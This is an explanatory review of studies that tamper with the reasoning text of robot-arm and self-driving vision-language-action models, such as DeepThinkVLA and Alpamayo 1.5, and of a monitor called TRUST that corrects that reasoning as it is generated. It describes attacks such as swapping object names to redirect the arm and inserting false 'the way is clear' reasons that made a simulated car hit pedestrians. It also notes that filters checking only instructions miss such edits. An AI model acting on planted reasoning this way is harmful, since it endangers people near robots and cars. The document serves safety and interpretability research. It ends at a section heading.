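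If the hypothesis were right, a wrong instruction with correct reasoning should also do less harm than wrong reasoning with a correct instruction. Instead, the wrong instruction did 17.2 points more harm, with an interval from 2.5 to 30.7. Trinh and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. Before they had the data, they calculated that ten tasks would give them only a 39% chance of detecting the effect they expected, so they downgraded the comparison to a descriptive one.

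The 38 points could have at least two causes. The wrong instruction may make the arm move towards something else, or the policy may act badly whenever its two texts disagree, as InstructVLA and MolmoAct seemed to. Trinh and colleagues suggest telling these apart by rewording the instruction without contradicting the reasoning, for instance with a synonym. That would help, though a synonym can itself cause a VLA trouble, as "hot plate" did for π0.5.

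### Wrong texts that name absent objects

With correct instructions and swapped reasoning, the robot reached the instruction's goal in 76.5% of trials. With swapped instructions and correct reasoning, it reached the reasoning's goal in 59.3%. The instruction seems to have somewhat more influence, but these results are weak evidence for ranking the two texts. In both conditions, the robot reached the goal in the correct text more often than not, possibly mainly because the wrong text was often impossible to follow.

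In Trinh and colleagues' test, most of the 29 names in the pool belong to objects that the Goal scene does not contain. If "milk" replaces "stove" in the reasoning, for example, the robot has no milk to reach for, so the stove named in the instruction has no real competitor. In Huang and colleagues' shuffled trials, by contrast, the scene held the objects for both tasks.

In five filmed trials of "turn on the stove", the word "stove" in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning was replaced with "basket", "moka pot", "milk", "cream cheese" and "cream cheese box", in that order. In the first three trials, the named object was absent, and the robot turned on the stove. In the last two, the cream cheese was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed the task. In one of these failures, it never touched the stove's knob.

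Five trials of one task prove little, but a rough calculation is consistent with them. Of the 28 names that could replace "stove", 10 refer to something in the Goal scene, if "black bowl" and "wooden cabinet" count as the bowl and the cabinet. If the robot failed exactly when the replacement was in the scene, it would succeed in about 64% of trials, close to the actual 60.0%. The rule can't hold for every task, though. Swapping names in the reasoning did not lower the success rate on "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". The robot succeeded in 98.3% of the 60 trials of that task, and some of the replacements must have been objects within reach.

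A failure could mean that the robot pursued the wrong object or that it hesitated until time ran out. In the failures the experimenters examined, the robot moved coherently towards a wrong goal, which is useful evidence of redirection, but they don't report how often this happened. They could settle much of this by scoring whether the robot achieves the goal in the swapped text wherever the scene allows it, which they name as an open test.

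A swapped instruction stays the same for the whole trial, but the program swaps the reasoning afresh in every cycle. A name keeps its replacement only as long as the new reasoning mentions the same objects in the same order, so the false target can change from the cream cheese to the plate halfway through a reach. A changing target probably misdirects the arm less than a fixed one. If so, consistently wrong reasoning could do more harm than the 20.8 points measured here.

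Edited or supplied reasoning reaches the action stage by a different software route from reasoning the policy has just generated. Trinh and colleagues sent the policy's own unedited reasoning through this route at a single moment of one trial, and the first motor command changed by at most 0.024, on a scale that presumably runs from −1 to 1. They did not repeat the check over whole trials. If the route itself does some damage, the 20.8-point figure overstates the harm from swapped reasoning, and the 47.8-point figure understates the recovery, which is the main result.

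### What each LIBERO suite needs from language

In an earlier test on all four LIBERO suites, Trinh and colleagues found that swapping object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. (The Goal figure differs slightly from 20.8 because they later rebuilt their software and ran the suite again.) Someone who had tested only the Object suite would have concluded that this policy's reasoning hardly matters.

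The files that define the tasks explain most of the pattern:

- In Goal, one scene serves ten different goals. The robot can open a drawer, turn on the stove or move any of several objects, and only language determines which.
- In Spatial, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one by its position, such as next to a certain object.
- In Object, every task is to put something in a basket. The instruction specifies what, but each of the ten tasks has its own scene.
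- In Long, most tasks have two parts, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it. Eight of the nine scenes belong to a single task.

In the Object suite, the instruction specifies which item goes into the basket, but a policy trained on the suite's ten scenes, each with one task, can recognize the scene and recall the item without the instruction. The Spatial suite allows a similar shortcut because its tasks start from different arrangements of the same objects, so a policy can tell from the arrangement which bowl to take.

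Using such shortcuts, Lian and colleagues' policy matched or came close to an ordinary VLA on every suite except Goal, even though it was never given an instruction. The last two columns of the table show how much DeepThinkVLA's success fell. The final column comes from a test in which Yin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with randomly generated content.

| Suite | Success of a VLA trained with instructions | Success when trained without them | Points lost to swapped names in the reasoning | Points lost to random reasoning |
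|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 19.3 | 36.6 |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The four suites rank in the same order by how much they depend on the instruction and by how much swapping object names in the reasoning hurts performance. Four suites are a small sample, and the measurements come from different models. Still, the simplest explanation is that the swap does little harm on Spatial, Long and Object because the robot needs neither the instruction nor the reasoning there. The small effect on those suites is not evidence that the robot follows the instruction over the reasoning.

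In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found the same divide when they gave robots the instruction for a different task and scored them on that task. One VLA design carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, and in 0% where the scene's layout identified it. A conflict between instruction and reasoning can be informative only in scenes where the layout doesn't identify the task, so Trinh and colleagues confined their main experiment to Goal.

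Random reasoning reduced performance on Goal more than swapped names did. This weakens the idea that the swap works mainly by sending the robot to another object, because random text doesn't describe a coherent goal. Trinh and colleagues also tried random tokens but found them less harmful than the swap, perhaps because the two groups randomized the text in different ways. Either way, part of the 20.8-point drop may come from reasoning that no longer makes sense, such as a paragraph about the knob on the cream cheese.

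### From a control surface to a narrower claim

Trinh and colleagues changed their claims during the project. The first experiments could show only that bad text does harm, because no trial paired correct reasoning with a wrong instruction. An earlier version of the paper, which included such trials, called the reasoning "a working control surface", meaning that text written into it steers the robot for better or worse. It also called the instruction the "primary grounding channel", because a wrong instruction did 1.82 times as much damage as wrong reasoning (38.0 points against 20.8). It treated the 38 points that remained lost as a measure of the instruction's direct effect on the arm.

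The October 2026 revision keeps every number but withdraws two of these interpretations. It now describes the 38 points only as the loss that remains when the reasoning is correct but the instruction disagrees with it. It says that comparing the two kinds of swap compares two experimental procedures, and no longer uses that comparison to rank the instruction against the reasoning.

Ranking the influence of the instruction against that of the reasoning would require swaps that are equally consistent, use the same software path and give the robot a wrong goal it can reach. The 38-point difference could come from confusion as easily as from obedience to the instruction. The claim about repair has the strongest support because it rests on the only comparison in which just the source of the reasoning differs. The claim that a robot can be steered to a chosen wrong object is plausible, and a few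 striking videos support it, but it lacks a success rate.

These results cover only one policy, in simulation. Trinh and colleagues chose DeepThinkVLA because its reasoning is plain text that they could replace before the action stage uses it, and they give no figures for other models. The question is not settled even for this model, as *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that other edits to its reasoning failed to move the arm in the intended direction. No one has tried the swap on a physical robot with this policy's full training. Yin and colleagues ran DeepThinkVLA on a real two-armed robot, and it succeeded in 45% of trials, but they left out the reinforcement learning because its trial and error would have been unsafe on hardware.

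When the instruction is wrong, correcting only the robot's reasoning helps a lot, but the robot succeeds in only 59.3% of trials, compared with 97.3% when the instruction is also correct. A supervisor therefore needs to correct both. Swapping object names in the reasoning also makes the robot fail more often, which points to a security gap. Filters and confirmation steps that check only the user's instruction would miss a later edit to the reasoning by someone with access to the software that runs between the reasoning and the action.

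## A second study of DeepThinkVLA in which edited reasoning changed little

Trinh and colleagues found that DeepThinkVLA fails more often when someone swaps the object names in its reasoning. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues altered the same policy's reasoning in seven ways, and none of the changes measurably affected how often it completed the instructed task. It did about as well with gibberish or no reasoning as with a correct description of the scene. The two studies' results are consistent for most kinds of edit but differ for object names. Differences in the tasks and names each group used could explain part of this disagreement.

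Karnik and colleagues ask two questions about a reasoning VLA. Correctability is whether a monitor can detect wrong reasoning and improve it while the model is still generating it. Actionability is whether the correction then changes the robot's behavior in the intended direction. In one of their examples, DeepThinkVLA's reasoning claims that the gripper is holding the cream cheese when the arm is still approaching it. Replacing this with a true description hardly changed the action chunk. (A driving model that they also tested responded much better to corrections.)

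### Correcting the reasoning word by word

Their method, TRUST, adds a separate model that takes in the camera images and the unfinished reasoning, and predicts whether the finished text will be correct. To get training data, they had DeepThinkVLA generate six paragraphs for each scene and kept the scenes in which the paragraphs contradicted each other, for example about whether the gripper was empty. A large vision-language model then judged each paragraph against the images. With $R_{<t}$ for the reasoning up to word $t$, the added model learned to estimate

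$$V(O, R_{<t}) = P(\text{the finished reasoning is correct} \mid O, R_{<t})$$

from 47,298 labelled paragraphs. When $V$ falls below a fixed threshold, TRUST takes the policy's ten most likely next words (strictly, tokens) and reweights them:

$$p_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\beta g(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the policy's probability for the word $w$, and $g(w)$ is the added model's log-odds that the reasoning will end up correct if $w$ comes next. The strength $\beta$ was 10 for DeepThinkVLA. Suppose the text so far is "the robot arm is now", and the policy gives "holding" a probability of 0.7 and "approaching" 0.3. If $g$ is 0.2 higher for "approaching", its probability relative to "holding" grows by a factor of $e^{10 \times 0.2} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, and its probability rises to 0.76. DeepThinkVLA's weights stay the same, and it generates the action chunk from the steered text as usual.

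The table gives the share of claims the judge marked correct, based on 996 paragraphs for each type of claim. In the comparison method, the policy writes 32 complete paragraphs and acts on the one the added model rates highest. This method takes about as long as TRUST.

| Claim about | Policy's own reasoning | With TRUST | Best of 32 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds something | 69.3% | 90.2% | 85.3% |
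| What to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| Where things are | 82.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Which object is which | 94.4% | 93.1% | 96.6% |

TRUST clearly improved the claims about the gripper's state and the next action. Its effects on the other two types of claim were too small to distinguish from chance. When it was used as a monitor, its output matched the judge's on 85.4% of the paragraphs.

Claude Opus 5 judged 42.8% of the policy's own paragraphs wrong, but this probably overstates how often the reasoning is wrong in ordinary use, because the scenes were chosen for their contradictions. Claude Opus 5 also appears to have supplied the training labels, so some of TRUST's gain may reflect that model's tendencies as a judge. A second judge confirmed the improvement for driving, but the researchers report no such check for manipulation. Still, those tendencies are unlikely to account for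 most of a 21-point gain on claims as simple as whether the gripper is holding something.

### Better reasoning, same success rate

Karnik and colleagues tested whether better reasoning improved the robot's performance in 1,509 episodes on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a harder version of LIBERO. The episodes used altered textures and lighting and added distractor objects. DeepThinkVLA completes nearly every task in the original benchmark, so testing there would have left almost no failures for TRUST to fix.

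The policy completed the instructed task in 78.86% of episodes with its own reasoning and 78.26% with TRUST. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. Those counts give a rough 95% interval for the overall change, from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.0, so TRUST almost certainly brought no large benefit.

The 145 changed outcomes show that the text affects the arm, but they are weak evidence that its meaning does. Very small disturbances can change whether a grasp succeeds. When Trinh and colleagues rebuilt their software and reran identical trials, outcomes changed in 3 of 200 trials with both texts intact and in 9 of 200 with a swapped instruction. If different wording mostly disturbs the arm's movements at random, new successes and new failures should roughly cancel out, as they did here.

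The average could also hide a benefit limited to some tasks. Only 390 of the episodes came from the Goal suite, where the robot needs language to know its task, so a 4-point gain there would raise the overall rate by about one point. Another 377 came from Object, where *LIBERO-Plus* found that robots usually still went for the original object when the instruction named a different one. Karnik and colleagues report no significant change in any of the four suites, but they don't give figures for each suite.

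### Replacing the reasoning outright

TRUST can only choose among words to which the policy already assigns a high probability. In a further test, the researchers replaced the reasoning before the action stage received it, and ran every version on the same 100 episodes. Four of the versions each invert one type of claim and leave the rest of the text unchanged. For example, "is now holding" becomes "is now not holding", and "grasp" becomes "release". All success rates below are for the instructed task.

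| Reasoning given to the action stage | Success rate | 95% interval for the change, in points | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – | – |
| Correct description | 89% | −2 to 8 | 19.1% |
| Gripper state inverted | 87% | −4 to 6 | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | −5 to 7 | 25.8% |
| Positions inverted | 88% | −3 to 8 | 24.2% |
| Next action inverted | 91% | 0 to 10 | 18.8% |
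| Gibberish | 90% | −1 to 9 | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 0 to 10 | 18.6% |

The robot succeeded in 91% of the episodes with inverted actions, although obeying them would have made it let go of things it should pick up. All seven replacements did slightly better than the policy's own reasoning, but they were all compared with the same baseline of 100 episodes. I would guess that the baseline was a little low by chance, not that reasoning hurts performance.

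The gripper commands did change in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks. But deleting the text had about as much effect as inverting the next action, so most of these changes don't seem to depend on the text's content. Some are probably shifts in timing, since an arm that arrives slightly later also closes its gripper later. The researchers also measured how far the gripper moved towards the object it was supposed to handle. No replacement changed that distance by more than 1.3 mm on average, and all the intervals included zero.

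### Why the policy can do without its reasoning

Removing DeepThinkVLA's reasoning also made very little difference in other tests. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) ran the policy on all four original LIBERO suites with its reasoning left empty. It succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.0% with reasoning, and their statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

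Reasoning may still have helped the policy during training. Yin and colleagues trained a version of DeepThinkVLA that never used reasoning, and it reached 93.8% on LIBERO. The ordinary version reached 97.0%, or 96.5% when they hid its reasoning from the action stage at run time. It therefore kept 2.7 points of its 3.2-point advantage with the reasoning hidden. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a policy based on a similar idea. Its action stage never receives the reasoning from the current cycle, yet the policy performs as well as a counterpart whose action stage does.

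Yin and colleagues suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses coherent reasoning when it has some and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the images. But the images can't be enough on the Goal suite, where every VLA tested in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) failed more than 90% of the time when the instruction was blank. DeepThinkVLA still succeeds in 96.0% of Goal trials with its reasoning hidden, so it must also be using the instruction.

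### What a motionless gripper can mean

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the reasoning. About 81% of the paragraphs stated an intent to grasp or release something. For each of these, they compared the gap between the gripper's fingers before the paragraph with the gap during the next action chunk, ignoring movements of 2 mm or less.

| During the next action chunk, the fingers | Policy's own reasoning | With TRUST |
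|---|---|---|
| Moved as stated | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Moved the opposite way | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Did not detectably move | 76.1% | about 76% |

A robot that followed its plan perfectly would produce a figure similar to the 76.1%, so that figure doesn't show that the robot ignored its plan. A normal Goal episode lasts 117 steps on average in Trinh and colleagues' trials, or about 12 action chunks. To put a bowl on a plate, the gripper has to close once and open once, so its fingers need to move in only about 2 of the 12 chunks and would stay still in the other 83%.

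Such cases are common because of how DeepThinkVLA learned to reason. In Yin and colleagues' annotations, the reasoning at each opening or closing of the gripper states what should happen before the next one. The reasoning can therefore mention a grasp long before the arm reaches the object. A repeated intent to grasp a bowl also requires no further movement if the fingers have already closed around it. The measure does not distinguish these cases from intents that the robot ignored.

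When the reasoning called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in only 8.7%. These movements in the opposite direction are harder to dismiss, though the reasoning may often have been wrong. In one scene, the reasoning was that the robot was holding a moka pot and should place it on the stove, but the gripper was empty, so the robot first needed to close its fingers on the pot.

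TRUST made the text and the finger movements agree more often, but the share of intents followed by any finger movement barely changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. Together with the flat success rate, this suggests that TRUST mostly made the text match what the gripper was going to do anyway. The replacement test is better evidence on this point than the 76.1%, because changing the stated action produced no matching change in behavior.

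### Reconciling the two studies

Most of these results fit what Trinh and colleagues had already found. Before their main experiment, they tried several other edits to the reasoning on all four LIBERO suites. Shuffling the sentences changed the success rate by no more than 2 points. Reversing direction words, which also turned "open" into "close", changed it by no more than 2.5 points. Only swapping object names lowered it substantially. TRUST barely changed the accuracy of object names, so these earlier results gave little reason to expect it to help much.

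The large recovery in their main experiment is also compatible with TRUST's lack of effect. Correct reasoning restored 47.8 points there because the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning gave the correct goal. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was always correct, and correcting a claim about the gripper gave the policy information it could already get from the camera.

The two studies conflict on object names. In Trinh and colleagues' test, swapping them caused an average loss of 8.3 points over the four suites, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.2. Karnik and colleagues say that their intervals limit any effect to roughly 10 points in either direction, which would allow such a loss, but their interval for changed object identities extends only to a loss of 5 points. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

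The choice of tasks could account for some of the gap. The swap lowered scores by 19.3 points on Goal but by an average of 4.7 on the other three suites, and a drop of 4.7 is just inside the second study's interval. Karnik and colleagues don't report which suites their 100 episodes came from. If few came from Goal, that would also help explain why gibberish did no harm in their study, when random reasoning had lowered scores on Goal by 36.6 points in Yin and colleagues' test.

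The edits may also have differed in strength. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every paragraph, including the names of landmarks. Karnik and colleagues edited a chunk's reasoning only if it contained a claim of the relevant type, and they don't list the replacement names. A milder edit can be harmless even in Trinh and colleagues' data. When they had a large language model rewrite the reasoning to be plausible but wrong, with instructions to name the wrong target, success fell by only 0.5 points. This is also some evidence against the idea, suggested by their five filmed trials, that naming another object on the table is enough to redirect the arm.

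The training stage probably doesn't explain the different results, since both groups used a version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning. But the scenes differed, because one group used the original LIBERO and the other apparently used the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Running the full name swap on Goal tasks in both benchmarks could show whether the scenes explain the results. For now, it makes sense for a person supervising DeepThinkVLA to check the object names in its reasoning, but there is little reason to expect that correcting its other claims will change what the arm does.

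## Driving models whose stated reasons are rewritten

Besides DeepThinkVLA, *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested one other policy, Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Correcting its reasoning made the car brake more and crash less often on difficult clips. Other groups have rewritten the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and similar models, with results that seem to conflict. In one simulation, a false statement that the road was clear made Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian. In another study, the model planned almost the same path whatever reason the researchers gave it.

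### A conflict with the road

A driving VLA takes in camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and often a route command such as "turn left". It writes a reason for its next maneuver, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and then plans a path, a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. Alpamayo's path has 64 points and covers 6.4 seconds.

Most of the driving experiments rewrite only the reason and leave the command unchanged. On the fruit table, the image supported either goal, so the conflict was between two texts. On the road, a reason such as "stop for the pedestrian" conflicts with the images, which show no pedestrian, and with the motion record, which shows a car moving steadily, but it doesn't contradict the command "go straight". If the car drives on, the command, the images or the motion record could be responsible, so the result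 doesn't show whether the command or the reasoning has more influence. The experiments do show how much a rewritten reason can make the car depart from what its other inputs support.

*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) changed the command instead of the reasoning by giving AutoVLA, a driving model, instructions that conflicted with the scene. The model's driving score fell from 88.2 to 70.7 because it often followed those instructions off the drivable area. A command can evidently make AutoVLA choose a path that conflicts with the images, which helps explain what happens when its reasoning changes.

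### Five edits and two controls

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models. AutoVLA generates a structured passage of reasoning, followed in the same sequence of tokens by codes that represent short movements. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and a separate planner then works from a single vector called the planning token. Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each write one sentence of reasoning, and an action expert plans the path using the model's internal state.

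They made five kinds of edit:

- **Deletion** removes the text, so "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" becomes an empty string.
- **Filler** keeps the length but not the content. "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" becomes a run of full stops and line breaks.
- **A rewritten decision** comes from a language model. In "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", it exchanged left and right.
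- **A negated decision** follows a fixed template. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed.
- **A borrowed decision** comes from another scene, so "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" gives way to "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle".

Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each reason. For a scene $s$ and an edit $T$, they measured

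$$d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_{\text{self}}(s))$$

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own reasoning, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the edit's measured effect is 0.6 m. A paraphrase control would have been useful for DeepThinkVLA, whose gripper commands changed in about a fifth of cases under almost any edit.

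For scale, they also blanked the camera images, which moved the models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The table shows each edit's effect minus the paraphrase effect, as a percentage of the blanking effect. AutoVLA has two columns because it ran on both datasets: 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, Nvidia's collection of real drives. ORION ran only on DriveLM, and the Alpamayo models ran only on PhysicalAI-AV.

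| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.0% | 25.9% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Filler | 16.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Rewritten decision | 8.3% | 10.1% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Borrowed decision | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with dots moved the path more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over the two models' three columns, removing the text and replacing it with dots moved the path by 15.65% of the blanking effect, while the other three edits moved it by 3.26%. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

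Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its stated reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, while each change of meaning moved the path by 14 to 19% of the blanking effect. InstructVLA showed a similar pattern with its instruction, since hiding the instruction did far less harm than contradicting it. Alpamayo R1 falls in between, since it responded to rewritten decisions but hardly to negated or borrowed ones.

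The comparison between models is not entirely even, because the last three edits replaced Alpamayo's whole sentence but only part of the text in AutoVLA and ORION. They changed AutoVLA's rationale for the action and the justification that follows ORION's recommended action, apparently leaving ORION's recommendation in place. These two models may appear insensitive to meaning partly because the edits left most of the original meaning intact.

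The percentages also don't measure how much of the car's path the text controls. Negating the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by only 1.97 m on average. A car at 8 m/s covers about 51 m in 6.4 seconds if it holds its speed and half that if it brakes steadily to a stop, so a car that fully followed a change from "stop" to "proceed" would end up about 26 m further on. Swapping "nudge left" and "nudge right" might require a change of only a meter or two, and the average includes both kinds of edit. The distances also leave out direction, so they don't show whether the car moved the way the new text described.

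### Agreement and dependence

A path agrees with the reasoning if the car does what the text describes, and depends on the reasoning if changing the text's meaning changes the path. Manalu and colleagues measured agreement separately. They took scenes in which the model's unedited reasoning called for going left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

AutoVLA's path went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 such scenes on DriveLM, and the typical "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 m apart. But giving it the decision from another scene barely changed its path. The route command probably explains both results. AutoVLA receives the command before it writes its reasoning and still has it when it plans the path, so "turn left" can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn without the sentence causing the turn. In *SafeDriveVLA*'s test, AutoVLA followed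 bad commands off the road, which fits this explanation.

Recorded drives, like the manipulation demonstrations, do little to teach a model to depend on text. *Language2Drive* (2026) recommends training a driving model on several feasible behaviors from the same starting scene, each with its own instruction, so that the model can't choose correctly without the instruction. Varying the stated reasons in the same way would presumably make the model depend more on them.

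Alpamayo 1.5's path went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, although this model responded most consistently to changed meaning. Alpamayo R1's path did so in 59 of 121. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m, the road shifts 2.5 m sideways over 50 m, so a car that correctly nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up farther right than it started. AutoVLA's paths are so far apart that many must be turns or lane changes, which are easier to classify.

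Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, dealt with this problem by comparing paths with the lanes on a map. They labelled 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. The path matched the reason in 74 of the 100 pairs whose reason they judged sound. That sample also includes many cases of staying in lane or changing speed, so the result doesn't contradict the 71 of 155, but it suggests that the model's overall agreement is better than chance.

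A car that ignores a stated reason to change lanes may be avoiding an error, since only 16 of the 42 reasons that called for a lane change were sound. When the reason was sound, though, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Training a model only for accurate paths doesn't remove such mismatches. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a judge found only 43.4% of one such model's outputs consistent overall.

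A path and a reason can also change together without one causing the other. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to Alpamayo R1's camera images in 1,996 scenarios. When the explanation changed, even by one word, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning that the path may have changed too. But heavy noise can disturb the text and the path independently, so the ratio shows only that they tend to change together. They also ran the model without letting it write its reasoning, which gives better evidence that the reasoning affects the path. Path errors were 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote its reasoning, although the shorter output without reasoning might have caused part of the difference.

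Manalu and colleagues found that editing the images could change a model's reasoning without a matching change in its path. They erased the object that the reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left around another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

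*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found the same separation when researchers slightly altered the facts that a driving model received as text alongside images. In a scene with a red light, the model still correctly reasoned that it should wait, but it planned to move.

### False obstacles in a simulator

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own text by the same method, which left the path unchanged except for differences of under 2 mm for ORION. They then inserted reasons to brake or accelerate on empty roads.

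When the substituted reasoning described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead, ORION planned to go about 0.2 m further over the next three seconds. When it drove with these texts throughout, its average speed rose from 6.45 m/s to more than 8 m/s. ORION had looked like the most faithful of the three models because, at low speeds, its planned motion agreed with 96.5% of its own statements about accelerating and 85.7% of those about slowing.

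One of ORION's own passages did slow it down, even though the passage recommended keeping speed and following the lane. It shortened the three-second plan by 0.43 m, compared with 0.42 m for the same words in random order and 0.82 m for the word "depicts" repeated to the same length. Changing the tokens therefore changes ORION's path, but the effect has nothing to do with what the text means. This matches Manalu and colleagues' result that altering ORION's decision does little, and it shows why comparing only the original text with an edited one isn't enough.

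Alpamayo 1.5 changed its plans in the direction the substituted reason called for. On an empty city street, the reason "Stop for the stationary car in the lane" shortened its two-second plan by 0.39 m on average, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. On a residential road, the model often hallucinated obstacles such as speed bumps and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When a reason to accelerate replaced its own, it finished the route all four times.

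A change of 0.39 m per plan is small, since firm braking from 8 m/s would shorten the distance covered in two seconds by about 8 m. But the car replans many times, each time starting slightly slower and with a motion record that now shows it slowing. When every reason included the false stationary car, the driven car was 2.1 m behind its normal position after 2 seconds, 10.2 m after 4 seconds and 20.1 m after 5.9 seconds.

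To see whether text could override a real danger, Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the road and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with a statement that the way was clear. With its own reasoning, the car always stopped. With the false reason, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and one in the center of the lane in three of four. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The model seems to follow the text when the visual evidence is faint and the images when it is strong.

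These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, so CARLA's simulated images may reduce the cameras' influence. Nguyen and colleagues call their figures upper bounds. ORION doesn't have this problem because its training data came from CARLA.

The older Alpamayo R1 responded much less, shortening its plan by 0.07 m for the false stationary car. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo 1.5 received specifically to make its reasoning and actions consistent. But they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe the post-training as the only difference between the models. Unless Manalu and colleagues are right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

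### Correcting the reasons while the car drives

The driving experiments in *When Reasoning Helps Action* are more relevant to real roads because their simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. Karnik and colleagues used TRUST, their method for steering a model's reasoning towards true statements as the model writes. TRUST raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons that one judge marked correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. On a smaller sample marked by a second judge, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%.

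In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model gave the green light for going straight as its reason to proceed. When the researchers replaced that reason with one for stopping at the arrow, the model planned to slow down, and the error of the best of its six paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

They then simulated 888 clips and looked separately at 300 hard ones, in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path.

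| Outcome | Own reasoning | Best of four reasons | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, hard clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Collisions or close encounters, hard clips | 20.33% | 19.00% | 16.67% |
| Largest distance from the recorded path, hard clips | 67.33 m | 61.67 m | 59.56 m |
| Collisions, all clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |

On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32 with TRUST. Over all 888 clips, they fell from 144 to 136, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The other 588 clips must therefore have had six more collisions with TRUST than without it. Only the clips where the car had already driven badly benefited, and clips chosen for a bad first run tend to improve somewhat on any second run. This tendency is unlikely to explain the whole result, because choosing the best of four reasons left collisions on the same clips unchanged.

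Statements about slowing, stopping or yielding also rose from 2,701 to 6,066 on the hard clips, and the total slowing that followed them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s (presumably an average per clip). Slowing per statement rose by about 27%, so most of the extra braking came from the larger number of statements. Only the text differed between the two sets of runs, so this is evidence that the driving depends on the reasoning as well as agreeing with it.

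It is less clear whether the new reasons had to be true. A method that simply added "slow down" whenever the scene looked difficult might also have reduced collisions, and nobody has run that comparison. TRUST also adds about 81% to the time the model needs for each decision, which is a long delay for a moving car.

Still, the same method improved the reasoning of both policies but the behavior of only the driving policy, not DeepThinkVLA. One likely reason is that the driving clips contain choices that the images don't settle, such as whether an arrow or a green light applies to the car's own lane. DeepThinkVLA could already get most of the corrected information from its camera.

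### Whether speed responds more than direction

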